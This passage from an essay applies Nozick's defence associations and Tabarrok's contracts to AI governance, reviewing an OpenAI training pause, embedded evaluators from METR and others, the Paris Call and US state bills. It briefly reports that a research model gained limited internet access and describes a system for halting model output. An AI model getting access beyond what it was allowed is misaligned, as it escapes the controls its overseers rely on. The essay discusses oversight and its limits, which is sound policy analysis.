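Its members could reply that building such a system is already an attack, so they are only using the right of defence that everyone has. But other associations might disagree, and the strongest would get its way. Nozick similarly expected the dominant association to act on its own judgement and punish anyone else who did the same, without claiming a special right to do so.

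### What AI companies have agreed to

In autumn 2026, several AI companies accepted limits or outside checks like those a defence association might ask of its members.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. Its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says that such training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. The pause shows that a leading company can stop voluntarily, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and no competitor had to do anything.

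Other arrangements let outsiders examine AI companies more closely. In October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow cuts. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. These agreements cover only the two companies and set out what the evaluators may see and publish. If evaluators judged a system dangerous and the company disagreed, they could warn the public, and customers and suppliers would have to decide whether to act.

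Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But those examiners work for the government, and the banks do not choose them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has more parties but requires less of them. The signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Tabarrok's contracts suggest a different design, in which a company accepts a strict limit that takes effect only once its main rivals have accepted it too. A company could sign such a contract without fear of falling behind, but any one of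 those rivals could block the limit by refusing to sign.

It is hard to tell how much of this the companies would have done without governments. France and Canada are parties to the Paris Call. Hashim and colleagues report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that some US states already require AI companies to report on safety, and that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. A company that expects such a law has a reason to invite evaluators of its own choosing first. The timing does not prove this motive, but it makes the agreements weak evidence for what companies would do in a society without a state. OpenAI's pause is better evidence because it followed the company's own accident, but it lasted only eleven days.
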